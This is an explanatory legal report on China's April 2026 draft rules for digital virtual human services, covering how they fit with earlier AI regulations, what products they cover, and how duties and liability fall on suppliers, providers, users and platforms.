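# China's 2026 draft rules on digital virtual humans and the AI regulations they build on

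## How Chinese AI rules are layered, and what the April 2026 draft is

A digital virtual human is a figure on a screen that looks like a person and can speak, move or hold a conversation. It may copy a real person or be invented. Chinese businesses use digital virtual humans to sell goods in livestreams, answer bank customers and guide patients through hospitals. On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published proposed rules for these services, titled the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comments) and called "the draft" below.

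China has no general AI law. Its regulators have instead written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and the labelling of AI content. Those rules build on broader laws on cybersecurity, personal data and civil rights. Much of the April 2026 draft refines or extends these older rules and laws, so its meaning depends on their current provisions.

### Statutes, regulations, departmental rules and standards

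Chinese law has a fixed order of rank. Statutes rank below the constitution, and the National People's Congress (the legislature) or its standing committee passes them. They include the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and the Civil Code. Regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank next. Among these, the Internet Information Services Measures are the basic regulation for anyone who runs a website or an app. They are under revision, and 国家互联网信息办公室 (2026), the CAC under its Chinese name, reopened public comment on a new text in July, after changes to the Cybersecurity Law.

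Departmental rules form the third rank. Ministries and ministry-level bodies such as the CAC issue them, often jointly. They bind companies but must stay within higher-ranking laws and regulations, which they usually name at the start. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions, which cover AI-generated media, are typical. Article 1 of the official text, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), gives three statutes and the Internet Information Services Measures, a State Council regulation, as the legal basis. Under Article 2, the provisions give way to any statute or State Council regulation that provides otherwise. A title doesn't reliably show a text's rank, because both that State Council regulation and the CAC's draft are called "measures".

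The last layer is technical standards. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, national standards prefixed GB are mandatory, while those prefixed GB/T are recommendations that regulators and companies often use to judge compliance. Cities also write standards, and Beijing's market regulator has circulated a draft on the security of virtual digital humans, *信息安全 虚拟数字人安全技术要求*.

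### Why China regulates AI service by service

Observers once expected a national AI law in 2024, according to MoFo Tech's *China's "Local-First" AI Ecosystem*, but China issued more sectoral rules and standards instead. Under what Legal 500 calls the "small-incision" approach, regulators wait until the risks of a technology or use become clear, then write a narrow rule for it. A departmental rule can follow a new product within a year or two because it does not have to pass through the legislature.

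The drawback of this method is that, without an AI statute, the CAC has to borrow authority from laws that the legislature wrote for other purposes. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) makes this point about the December 2025 draft of the rules on AI companions. The CAC has borrowed from more texts as the subject matter has grown. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions name four higher-ranking texts, while the companion draft named eight, including the Civil Code and State Council regulations on network data and on protecting minors online.

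The Cybersecurity Law now gives AI rules a basis in statute. Its new Article 20, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. It places no detailed duties on companies. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates both the article and a commentary on it by the law professor Zou Xuegeng. Zou reads the amendment as confirming in statute an approach that the lower-level rules on deep synthesis and generative AI had already worked out.

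A comprehensive AI law is still only planned. The National People's Congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and in May 2026 the State Council called for faster work on a comprehensive law in its own plan. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up the AI law, as IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported. It repeated the promise on 3 November, when Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, spoke of safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang also offered companies transition periods and "regulatory sandboxes", supervised settings in which they can test products under relaxed rules, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026). A day later, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no dedicated national AI statute.

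Two groups of scholars have published model laws, one of which includes licences for high-risk AI, but neither text has legal force. Any future statute would outrank the CAC's rules, including the draft, and could require changes to them.

### The four earlier AI instruments and the two statutes under them

The algorithm recommendation provisions came first, in March 2022. The CAC issued them with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator. They cover services that use algorithms to decide what people see, from video feeds to shopping results, and were written out of concern that such systems could steer opinion and behaviour without people noticing. They also introduced algorithm filing, which requires services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to register their algorithms with the CAC. Later rules have reused this requirement.

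The 2022 deep synthesis provisions, issued by the CAC and the ministries of industry and public security, have been in force since 10 January 2023. They govern technology that generates or edits text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes, and are aimed at deepfakes and cloned voices. Providers must verify their users' identities, manage content and mark synthetic material.

These provisions already covered digital virtual humans. *深度合成技术合规篇* (段, 徐 and 王, 2022), part of a series on virtual humans from the law firm Han Kun, analysed them under the CAC's proposal in August 2022, before the provisions were final. It called deep synthesis one of the key technologies for making virtual humans. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a later Han Kun survey, lists the generation of virtual figures among the techniques that the provisions cover and gives virtual-idol apps as an example.

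Large language models then raised questions about training data and the reliability of answers at scale, which the 2023 generative AI measures address. Seven bodies led by the CAC issued the measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They require lawful training data, protection of personal information and ways for users to complain and have errors corrected. Under Article 2 of 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), they do not apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

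The 2025 labelling measures cover AI content once it circulates. The CAC released them on 14 March 2025 with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting regulator, and they have applied since 1 September 2025 (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI generated and synthetic content*, 2025). They combine explicit labels, which people can see or hear, with implicit labels written into a file's data for machines to read, and they require platforms to check for the implicit ones. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, supplies the technical detail.

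All of these rules build on two statutes that are not specific to AI. The PIPL, in force since November 2021, controls how organisations collect and use personal data. The Beijing Internet Court has applied it to the facial information that face-swapping apps process. The Civil Code protects personality rights, which cover a person's name, likeness, reputation, privacy and related interests, including voice. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court decided China's first case on an AI-generated voice and held that recreating a recognisable voice without consent can infringe the speaker's rights.

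On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines for AI disputes. Xinhua's summary, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), says they treat making or spreading a recognisable digital replica of someone without consent as an infringement. A person whose face is used for an unauthorised virtual host can therefore sue now, regardless of what happens to the draft.

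### The draft of 3 April 2026

The CAC gave the public until 6 May 2026 to comment. According to 中国之声's national radio report *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), the draft has 27 articles in five chapters: general provisions, protection of rights and interests, service norms, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary provisions. Most of the substantive rules are in the second and third chapters, which cover consent to the use of a person's data, respect for others' rights, the protection of minors, prohibited uses, labelling and day-to-day management.

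These chapters link the draft to higher law. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), by a partner at the law firm Anjie Broad, connects the provisions on name, likeness and reputation to the Civil Code and those on personal information to the PIPL. For services able to sway public opinion, the draft directs companies to use the filing procedure in the 2022 algorithm recommendation provisions rather than creating a separate one.

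The draft does not fit neatly with the Civil Code, which requires a platform to act when a rights holder notifies it of an infringement. The draft would require providers to suspend or end a service immediately when they find a significant risk. CTILS warn that the two systems could conflict or unintentionally widen platforms' liability, and ask the CAC to explain how they relate. A departmental rule cannot amend the Civil Code, so if the boundary is unclear, companies and courts would have to work out how much of the newer duty is valid.

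According to most accounts, misuse prompted the draft. CTILS points to the many reported cases of people uploading unauthorised AI content that imitates others, faster than ordinary enforcement can keep up with. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) lists fraud, impersonation and harmful AI-generated content as the targets. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, by 黄 for the law firm Huiye, links the draft to the rapid spread of virtual humans through retail marketing, customer service and livestreaming.

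Another cause is that the tools have become cheap and simple. Yu Xun, a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, told 中国之声 that responsibility for complex technology used to fall on a few large platforms, but now any ordinary user can create and publish a virtual human. This helps explain why the draft puts duties on users as well as on the companies that supply virtual humans.

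Li reported that the CAC says it wants to promote the "healthy and standardized development" of these services while protecting the public interest and order online. In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (2026), Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, credits the draft with encouraging research, cooperation between universities and industry, and demonstration projects in government and public services. GDN Online emphasized the prohibitions, which it took as a sign of Beijing's effort to keep control as AI advances. The two readings are compatible, but the draft encourages development in general terms and backs its restrictions with fines.

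The draft is not in force. *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), a page in Digital Policy Alert's global regulation database, recorded that the comment period closed on 6 May and listed the proposal as "processing consultation". On 5 August, Chen was still urging the government to bring it into effect soon, with more detailed lists of duties and standards for penalties. No final version had been found by early December 2026.

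An eight-month wait for a final text is not unusual. The CAC published its proposal for the 2022 deep synthesis provisions on 28 January 2022 and the final text on 25 November, ten months later. The labelling measures took about six months, and the companion-AI measures less than four. Article numbers and definitions in the virtual human draft could also change before it is final. The companion-AI draft, for example, covered emotional interaction with AI in general, while the final text covers only sustained emotional interaction and excludes customer service and work assistants.

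### Layers by product form

Lawyers also use "layered" in a sense unrelated to rank. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that Han Kun published on 20 April, groups the new rules of spring 2026 by the form in which people encounter AI. The companion-AI measures cover interaction, the draft covers the virtual image, and the industry ministry's published system of standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI covers the physical robot, with ethics review underlying all three layers.

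Each layer addresses a different risk. For companions, the risk is emotional manipulation. For virtual humans, it is that people mistake them for a particular person, or that they exploit someone's face and voice. Robots can injure people and record them in their homes. 段 and colleagues argue that a companion that exists only as text or voice often draws stronger feelings from its users, because nothing visible limits what they imagine, so risk does not simply rise as AI becomes more lifelike.

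A product that has several forms falls under several sets of rules at once. The example in the analysis is a care robot for the elderly with a realistic human face. It holds emotional conversations, presents an identity and moves around a home, and no single rule covers all of that. The lawyers therefore advise companies to start by checking the product for three features, each of which brings in another set of rules: sustained emotional interaction, appearance as an identifiable figure, and the ability to sense and act in physical space.

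The three layers differ greatly in legal force, however. The companion-AI measures have bound providers since 15 July 2026, the virtual human draft is not yet binding, and the robot layer consists of technical standards. Until the draft takes effect, a company must look to the deep synthesis provisions, the labelling measures, the PIPL and the Civil Code for rules on the virtual image.

The base of the scheme, a set of trial measures on AI ethics review, is already in place. Ten government departments, led by the industry ministry, issued the measures in spring 2026. 段 and colleagues say they were published and took effect on 2 April, while 解 and colleagues and Legal 500 put the start in March. The measures apply to universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do AI research and development. These organisations must set up an ethics committee that includes technical,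 ethical and legal specialists, register it on a national platform and report every year. Smaller firms can use outside review centres.

Reviewers look at human wellbeing, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. For virtual humans, 段 and colleagues expect reviewers to focus mainly on whether the developer used sensitive personal data lawfully (privacy) and whether people can tell that the figure is virtual (transparency).

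Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These are systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems used in settings with safety or health risks. The lawyers think a large-scale virtual news anchor or an AI opinion leader might fall into the second category. A developer can skip the expert review if the product has already gone through a registration, filing or approval process that makes ethics a condition. Algorithm filing would therefore exempt a virtual human service only if the filing included an ethics test.

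## What counts as a digital virtual human

The draft's supplementary provisions define a digital virtual human as a virtual digital figure that exists in the non-physical world and simulates human appearance. It is created with graphics, digital image processing, AI or similar technologies, and driven by a real person or a computer. It also has characteristics such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality. Huang Chunlin (黄) and 中国之声 both give the Chinese wording, and CTILS translates it into English. A figure must meet every element, but the definition is broad because most elements offer alternatives.

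### The elements of the definition

Robots are excluded because a digital virtual human must have a non-physical existence. Before the draft existed, the lawyers 何, 宋 and colleagues made the same distinction in *虚拟数字人系列之一*, the first part of Han Kun's series on virtual humans. They wrote that a digital human needs a display to exist on, unlike a robot or android, which has a body. A robot whose head is a screen showing an animated face is harder to classify, because the face itself is only an image.

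The list of technologies is open-ended and AI is only one item on it, so a character that an artist models by hand in ordinary graphics software qualifies. CTILS describes the definition as technology-neutral enough to cover future techniques.

The part of the definition about how a figure is driven excludes almost nothing. According to Huang, a human driver usually controls the figure in real time through voice mapping and motion capture, which copies a performer's movements. Without a human driver, the figure relies on a model's output or preset logic, so one that plays back a fixed script also counts.

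Human appearance narrows the definition more than any other element, but the requirement sets no minimum level of realism. The definition covers invented faces as well as copied ones. It does not require a risk that users will mistake the figure for a specific person, which is the risk 段 and colleagues emphasise. 解 and colleagues list virtual hosts, AI actors and virtual idols among the uses the draft covers. Some of the best-known idols, such as Luo Tianyi and Hatsune Miku, do not correspond to any real person.

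The Chinese text of the draft joins the listed characteristics with "or", so a single characteristic is enough. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, uses "and" instead, saying that digital humans feature voice, behaviour, interaction capability "and" personality. Under Tang's wording, a presenter that reads out a script but cannot answer questions would fall outside the draft. The industry definition used by 何 and colleagues did require interactivity, so the draft is wider on this point.

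Still pictures are a borderline case. A computer-generated portrait on its own has no voice or behaviour, but a virtual influencer known mainly through photographs may have a name, a life story and first-person captions, which together could amount to a personality. Chen's remark that virtual humans are no longer static images is about how the technology has advanced and does not interpret the definition.

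### Services to the public within China

The draft applies only to internet information services that organisations or individuals provide to the public within China through digital virtual humans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures* and Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*. A figure can therefore meet the definition and still be outside the draft.

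The territorial condition concerns where the public is, and the provider may be elsewhere. 贾 and 龙 examined nearly identical wording in the December 2025 draft of the companion-AI rules. They noted that it did not limit providers to Chinese or foreign entities and, read literally, could cover services supplied from abroad. On the same reading, an overseas agency that streams a virtual singer to fans in China would need to comply with the virtual-human draft. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a stream that people in China can open but that is not aimed at them.

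The word "public" is also open to interpretation. When Huang advises retailers on checking a supplier's registrations under the existing generative AI rules, he treats services to the public as more than consumer products. If the CAC read the draft the same way, a company that sells virtual presenters only to other businesses could not assume it was exempt.

According to Huang, Article 3 of the draft requires companies in regulated fields such as medicine, education, broadcasting and games to also follow the rules of their own sector. For example, a hospital that gives advice through a virtual nurse must still follow medical regulations.

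### How the scope differs from the 2022 and 2023 rules

The 2022 deep synthesis provisions depend on technique. Under Article 23 of the provisions, deep synthesis means using deep learning, virtual reality or other algorithms of the generating and synthesising type to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The article then lists examples:

- writing, changing the style of a text, and question-and-answer dialogue
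- turning text into speech, and converting or editing voices
- generating music and editing background sound
- generating, replacing or manipulating faces, and manipulating posture
- generating, enhancing or restoring other parts of images and video
- making digital characters and virtual scenes by 3D reconstruction or digital simulation

A virtual human usually combines several of these techniques. Using the CAC's January 2022 proposal, 段, 徐 and 王 matched a virtual human's appearance to face generation or replacement, its voice to speech synthesis, and the movements of a human-driven figure to posture manipulation. The proposal's item on 3D reconstruction, as they quoted it, mentioned only virtual scenes, and the final text added digital characters.

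The 2022 provisions require an algorithm of the right type, whereas the draft depends on what the audience sees. If two shops use identical animated sales assistants, one generated by AI and the other drawn and animated by hand, both are digital virtual humans under the draft, but the provisions clearly cover only the first. The gap may be small in practice, because "digital simulation" is a loose term and AI now does much of the work in animation. An article on the legal website Mondaq describes the draft as extending existing rules on deep synthesis and AI content to digital avatars. That description fits most products but leaves out figures made without AI.

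The draft is also worded to apply based on where the public is, which makes it easier to apply to a figure produced and operated abroad than the 2022 provisions. Article 2 of those provisions covers the use of deep synthesis within China to provide internet information services, wording that focuses on where the provider uses the technology.

The 2023 generative AI measures apply to companies that offer the public a service that can generate text, images, audio or video. The service doesn't have to involve a human figure, and a human figure that doesn't involve such a service can fall outside the measures. 解 and colleagues list internal company use, news publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation as outside the measures. The measures' own exception for the last three is narrower and applies only where the state has separate rules for those activities, so a studio that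 uses an AI actor is not automatically exempt.

### Six test cases

The table applies the three texts to six products. The answers for the draft assume that its wording stays the same in the final version.

| Product | The draft | 2022 deep synthesis provisions | 2023 generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performer behind a motion-capture avatar | Covered | Depends on the software | Not covered if the performer supplies the words and movements |
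| AI shopping host cloned from a real presenter | Covered | Covered | Covered if it generates answers for viewers |
| Talking cartoon mascot | Covered if it looks human; unclear if it is an animal | Covered if a synthesis algorithm makes the image or voice | Covered if it generates replies for the public |
| Text-only chatbot | Not covered | Covered | Covered if open to the public |
| Face-swapped video clip | Unclear | Covered | Covers a public app that makes the swap, not the person who posts the clip |
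| Avatar for internal staff training | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered |

The PIPL and the Civil Code apply separately, so anyone who uses a real person's face or voice in one of these products has to consider both, whatever the table shows. The 2025 labelling measures apply where AI generates or synthesises the content, so they matter most for the cloned host, the chatbot and the face-swapped clip.

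The draft clearly covers motion-capture avatars, because its definition expressly includes figures driven by real people. CTILS confirms that this includes avatars that copy a person's expressions, movements and speech in real time. According to 解 and colleagues, the draft would also forbid infringing the rights of the person driving the avatar, including rights over personal information and the freedom to choose work. The older rules are harder to apply. The 2022 provisions apply if software uses a synthesis algorithm to turn camera footage into a moving face. If sensors only move the joints of a hand-built 3D model, a company could argue that nothing is synthesised, although the mention of digital simulation in Article 23 weakens that argument. Whether such an avatar needs an AI label is a separate question.

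The cloned shopping host meets every element of the draft's definition. It also uses face generation and voice synthesis, which are both named in the 2022 provisions. It is less clear whether the 2023 measures apply. A host that uses a language model to answer viewers' questions is generating content for the public. But if the host repeats a recorded sales pitch, it only shows viewers finished content, so the measures are more likely to apply to the supplier whose tool made the recording than to the shop. Huang adds that virtual hosts are subject to the laws on advertising, unfair competition and pricing.

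The phrase "human appearance" makes the mascot hard to classify. Huang counts cartoon figures, most of them original brand characters, as a type of digital virtual human, so a talking cartoon shop assistant would be covered. A talking panda has a voice, behaviour and probably a personality, but it does not look human. A panda that walks upright, wears a uniform and has human facial expressions could be argued either way. Animal mascots are common in advertising, so companies would benefit from a sentence on this in the final text.

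Read literally, the same broad definition also covers a human character in a cartoon film, who is made with graphics, looks human, speaks and moves. 何 and colleagues included computer-generated film characters in their overview of virtual humans. The CAC seems unlikely to want every animated film on a streaming site to carry a "digital human" notice throughout. The scope clause would have to exclude such films, on the argument that a streaming site provides films but does not provide its service "through" the characters in them.

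The draft would not cover a text-only chatbot or a voice-only assistant, because neither has an appearance. Both earlier instruments do cover a public chatbot, since the listed deep synthesis techniques include dialogue and the 2023 measures include text generation. The companion-AI measures may also apply, because they extend to interaction by text, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). A chatbot with a lifelike portrait, a name and a consistent character is harder to classify, because users see a human appearance combined with interaction and personality. It is not clear whether a still image beside a chat window is enough to make the whole product a digital virtual human.

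The face-swapped clip is the least certain of the six to qualify under the draft. Taken separately, each element of the definition fits, because image processing produces a human-looking figure that speaks and moves, and the person originally filmed drives it. But the clip is also an edited recording of a real person, which many people would not call a virtual figure. CTILS names unauthorised face-swapping among the abuses the draft addresses, which favours including it. A livestreamer who wears someone else's face in real time is closer to the ordinary idea of a human-driven avatar than someone who posts a single altered clip.

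Victims of face-swapping can already sue, whether or not face-swaps count as digital virtual humans. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidelines, people can also get swift protection when AI content threatens serious and irreversible harm. Xinhua gives the example of a person whose face has been digitally altered.

An avatar that trains only a company's own staff can fully meet the definition, but it appears to fall outside the draft because the service does not reach the public. The 2023 measures do not apply for the same reason. The 2022 provisions have no express "public" condition, so whether they apply depends on whether a closed company system counts as an internet information service. Article 7 of the draft, on sensitive personal information, is addressed to "any organisation or individual" and could be read to cover non-public services, although the scope clause suggests otherwise.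 In any case, a company that models its virtual trainer on an employee must comply with the PIPL. Posting the training videos online would change the position, but it is uncertain whether sharing them with independent dealers or franchisees would.

### Huang's classification by form

The draft's definition does not sort virtual humans by risk. Huang offers retailers a practical classification with four dimensions.

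| Dimension | Types | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 2D or 3D | 2D suits simple marketing; 3D is more common in immersive displays, livestreams and interactive settings |
| Driving | Human-driven or not | Real-time control by a person, or a model's output and preset logic |
| Source of the image | Real person or cartoon | Based on performers, employees or influencers, or an original brand character |
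| Interaction | Interactive or not | Responds through speech, vision or emotional feedback, or only presents information |

Huang considers a 3D, interactive, human-driven figure based on a real person to be the riskiest combination and the one that faces the most complex legal requirements. The guide does not explain why, but some reasons are clear. Both the person whose likeness the figure uses and the person who drives it may have rights in it. Viewers could also mistake it for the real person, and it can respond to them directly.

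The ranking is a lawyer's rule of thumb with no legal effect, and it is open to question. A cloned host that runs on a language model scores lower because nobody drives it, yet it can make false claims about a product with no human present to stop it. Form is also a poor guide to a figure's purpose, since a flat cartoon that recommends shares could do more damage than a lifelike 3D singer.

Chen would therefore classify services by use, depth of interaction and extent of influence. High-risk uses such as medical diagnosis and financial trading would need a licence and auditing throughout, while entertainment and basic customer service would face lighter supervision, mostly during or after operation. Chen's scheme would be a better basis for setting legal duties, but Huang's is more useful to a retailer at the design stage, when it can still choose an invented face over a real one.

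## Who is responsible: suppliers, providers, users and platforms

Several businesses are usually involved in putting a virtual presenter in front of viewers. One writes the software that moves the face, another rents out the finished figure, a brand or its agency decides what the figure will say, and a platform shows the result. The draft sorts these businesses into roles, and one company can hold several at once.

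### The four roles

A technical supporter is an organisation or individual that supplies the technology behind a digital virtual human service. CTILS gives AI model developers and cloud companies as examples. Huang adds suppliers of speech synthesis, motion capture and animation engines, including a corporate group's in-house technology company.

A service provider offers the virtual human service itself. Huang takes this to mean giving the public in China a direct way to make or publish virtual humans, as specialist avatar platforms do, though a retailer can also be a provider. CTILS also counts businesses that deploy virtual customer service staff as providers.

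A service user is an organisation or individual that uses such a service to make, copy or publish information. Shoppers who watch a virtual host are not service users. Huang usually classes brands as service users. Distributors, marketing companies, firms that run online shops for brands, and agencies that manage influencers may also qualify.

A dissemination platform carries the result to its audience. Huang's examples include Douyin (TikTok's Chinese sister app), the shopping sites JD and Tmall, and the social app Xiaohongshu.

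CTILS, whose author is at Anjie Broad, counts three regulated categories and leaves out platforms, while 段 and colleagues at Han Kun count four. The counts seem to differ because CTILS lists the roles for which it quotes a definition from the draft, while 段 and colleagues list every party with responsibilities, including platforms, which share the labelling duty under Article 13. CTILS also calls providers' duties "platform obligations", which makes it harder to distinguish providers from platforms. The two roles can overlap in practice, since a video app that offers its own avatar-making tool is both a provider and a dissemination platform.

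The draft applies well beyond the technology industry. GALA's *New Draft Rules for Digital Avatars and Virtual Humans in China*, a note by advertising lawyers, tells marketing teams that brands, agencies, networks and platforms may all have responsibilities alongside AI developers, depending on their role. The lawyers see this as a sign that regulators now regard avatars as mainstream commercial media, and they advise brands to review campaigns that are already running.

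### What each role must do

Some of the draft's rules apply to companies in any role, including Article 7 on sensitive personal information. Articles 11, 12 and 18 deal with unlawful and harmful uses, including false promotion and fraud. Huang summarises Articles 15, 17 and 23 as requiring "relevant" parties to keep logs and help the authorities with inspections.

The table shows the duties that fall on particular roles, according to Huang and CTILS. A dash means that neither names that role for the duty.

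| Duty | Article | Technical supporter | Service provider | Service user | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a "digital human" label on screen | 13 | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use lawfully sourced data for a specific purpose and keep it secure | 14 | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Monitor risks, review content, plan for emergencies, warn against overuse, keep logs | 15 | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Act against illegal use, handle complaints, sign service agreements | Among 15, 16 and 20 | – | Yes | – | – |
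| File algorithms, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people | 21 | Yes | Yes | – | – |

The law firms do not fully agree on who must carry out the daily work in Article 15. Huang writes that it binds users as well as providers. CTILS introduces Articles 15, 16 and 20 as measures for both, but names only providers in each item of its list. Huang's reading has more support. 段 and colleagues and Chen both describe content review and emergency response as shared duties, and Li reported that users would have duties similar to those of providers. Digital Policy Alert also names both groups in relation to data.

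The duties to act against illegal use, handle complaints and sign service agreements suit a provider better. Measures against illegal use include rechecking a customer's identity, restricting functions and ending the service, which only the company that runs the service can do. GALA assigns the complaints channel to "platforms", probably using the word as loosely as CTILS does.

### How much of this is new

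段 and colleagues write that the draft is the first to distinguish the four parties. That is hard to dispute for virtual human services, because no earlier CAC rule deals with those services alone, but it is mostly wrong for Chinese AI regulation as a whole. Article 23 of the 2022 deep synthesis provisions already defines the service provider, the technical supporter and the service user in almost the same words. 段's 2022 article with 徐 and 王 had already noted that the CAC's proposal set information security duties for both providers and users.

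Earlier AI rules also placed duties on platforms. Article 13 of the 2022 provisions requires app stores to check the security assessments and filings of deep synthesis apps, and to reject, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. The 2025 labelling measures extended duties to platforms that carry AI content. 段 and colleagues themselves trace regulating both the source and the platform back to the 2022 provisions.

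The draft slightly changes the definition of a service user. The 2022 definition covered anyone who used a service to make, copy, publish or disseminate information. The draft's definition, as both Huang and CTILS give it, leaves out dissemination, which is now a separate role.

A much larger change is to the duties of service users. The 2022 provisions make providers supervise users by verifying their identities (Article 9), reviewing inputs and outputs (Article 10), and warning, restricting or cutting off those who break the rules. Providers must also add the labels (Articles 16 and 17). Users have few duties beyond not producing illegal content or fake news (Article 6) and not removing labels (Article 18). If they edit someone's face or voice, the provider or technical supporter must remind them to inform that person and obtain separate consent (Article 14). Article 22, on penalties, names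 only providers and technical supporters, although the police and the criminal courts can still act against anyone.

段 and colleagues stress that the draft would give users the same responsibility as providers for disclosing that a figure is virtual, reviewing content and responding to emergencies. The disclosure duty is the least new of these, because the 2025 labelling measures already require people who post AI-generated content to declare it. The other two would change how a brand works, because a shop that rents a virtual host today can leave most AI compliance to its supplier. Under the draft, it would need its own reviewers and logs, and a plan for taking a broadcast down.

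Technical supporters would see less change. They already follow the filing procedure under Article 19 of the 2022 provisions, and the draft repeats it. The 2022 provisions also require them to secure their training data, review their algorithms regularly and, if they offer tools that generate or edit faces or voices, carry out a security assessment. Those duties would continue for any virtual human made with deep synthesis.

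### A cosmetics livestream

Suppose a cosmetics brand hires an agency to promote a face cream. The agency rents an avatar from a vendor, writes the script and streams on Douyin. The avatar, an invented woman, tells viewers that she has used the cream for a month and that her dark spots have gone.

The vendor is a service provider if it runs the system on which customers make and stream their figures. If it only supplies an animation engine to another company that runs such a system, it is a technical supporter. The agency is a service user because it makes and publishes the stream. The brand is very probably one too, especially if the stream runs on the brand's own account. A brand that only pays the bill could argue that it does not "use" the service, but Huang starts by assuming that brands are users. Douyin is the dissemination platform, and would also be a provider if the avatar were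 made with its own tools.

It is unclear whether a brand with a virtual salesperson is a user or a provider. CTILS counts a business that deploys a virtual customer service agent as a provider, and the same reasoning might apply to the brand. The brand would then need a complaints channel and formal service agreements, which users do not need.

#### Who answers for the false claim

GALA notes that false promotion is already illegal in China, so the draft's ban on it mainly confirms that virtual humans get no special treatment. Responsibility therefore depends mostly on existing advertising law, which Chinese lawyers debated at length in autumn 2026. In August, an AI character from a short drama had told viewers that her coloured contact lenses felt comfortable after a whole day. Such lenses are medical devices in the highest risk class, and the Advertising Law bars endorsers from recommending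 any medical device. The producer withdrew the video after complaints, as the state broadcaster CCTV reported in *AI数字人“亲测有效”？虚拟医生带货卖药，责任谁来担？* (2026).

A face cream is easier to advertise, but the avatar in the example cannot have used it, so her story is untrue even if the cream works. The Advertising Law requires endorsers to have used the product. Zhu Wei of China University of Political Science and Law told Workers' Daily, in *AI虚拟人代言产品“亲测有效”，是否站得住脚？* (2026), that a virtual human cannot do so in the law's sense. Li Huaisheng, of the same university, told CCTV that it may be false advertising for an avatar to describe an experience that only a real person could have.

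A virtual human cannot be held liable as an endorser because the law limits endorsers to natural persons, legal persons and other organisations, so liability has to fall on the businesses behind it. Zhao Jingwu, of Beihang University's law school, considers the exclusion of virtual humans a gap that merchants exploit, according to *舆论呼吁厘清“AI虚拟人”代言的法治边界* (2026), a survey of opinion by the legal news site 法治网.

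Experts differ on which business should be liable first. Those whom CCTV consulted start with the advertiser, which must ensure that the content is true. They say the publisher, the endorsement agency and the maker of the avatar have a duty to review it, and that an "AI-generated" label does not excuse anyone. For avatars with no real-life counterpart, Zhu starts with the publisher of the advertisement. If the publisher cannot bear the liability, the advertiser and the advertising agent should share it. Under both approaches, the brand is first in line if the stream runs on its own account. If the stream runs on the agency's account, Zhu's approach would put the agency first.

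The vendor's liability is the least certain. Zhu wants the law to clarify whether an avatar's developers and users are jointly liable, and commentators surveyed by 法治网 ask whether the manufacturer or the software company should be held responsible. A Beijing case publicised by the national market regulator in September 2026 suggests that the business selling the goods is liable. A food business had used an AI avatar in its livestream to claim that an ordinary food could boost immunity. Workers' Daily reported that the business had broken the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and that using an avatar did not exempt it from liability.

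Under the draft, the CAC could also penalise each company for failing in its own duty, regardless of who compensates the customers. The agency and probably the brand would have to explain why their review missed the claim. The vendor would have to act once it discovered the violation. Douyin would share responsibility for the label and would still have its Civil Code duties.

A vendor has a weaker case for blaming its customer if its software wrote the script as well as generating the avatar. A Workers' Daily reporter tried an avatar app that generates sales scripts automatically, and found some apps charging as little as 28 yuan (about $4) a week. CCTV's reporter asked another app for a video of a medical worker selling a medicinal plaster and received it within minutes, although the Advertising Law bars using medical staff in such advertising. Article 10 of the 2022 provisions already requires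 the vendor to review what its system produces.

Chen reads the draft as dividing responsibility between providers and users on the principle that whoever actually controls the figure is ultimately responsible. CTILS, Huang and 段 and colleagues do not mention this principle, so it is safer to treat it as Chen's interpretation. The principle would work well if the agency wrote the script, but it would be much harder to apply if a language model improvised the claim in reply to a viewer's question, because the vendor built the model and the agency chose to put it on air.

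#### What the service agreements must settle

The draft would require the provider to sign service agreements with its technical supporters and its users, according to CTILS. The agreements would have to set out each side's rights and obligations on content security and data collection, use and storage. In the example, the vendor would need one agreement with the company that supplies its voice engine and another with the agency. It would also need one with the brand if the brand is a service user. The 2022 provisions mention service agreements only briefly, requiring providers to improve them and to remind technical supporters and users of their security obligations.

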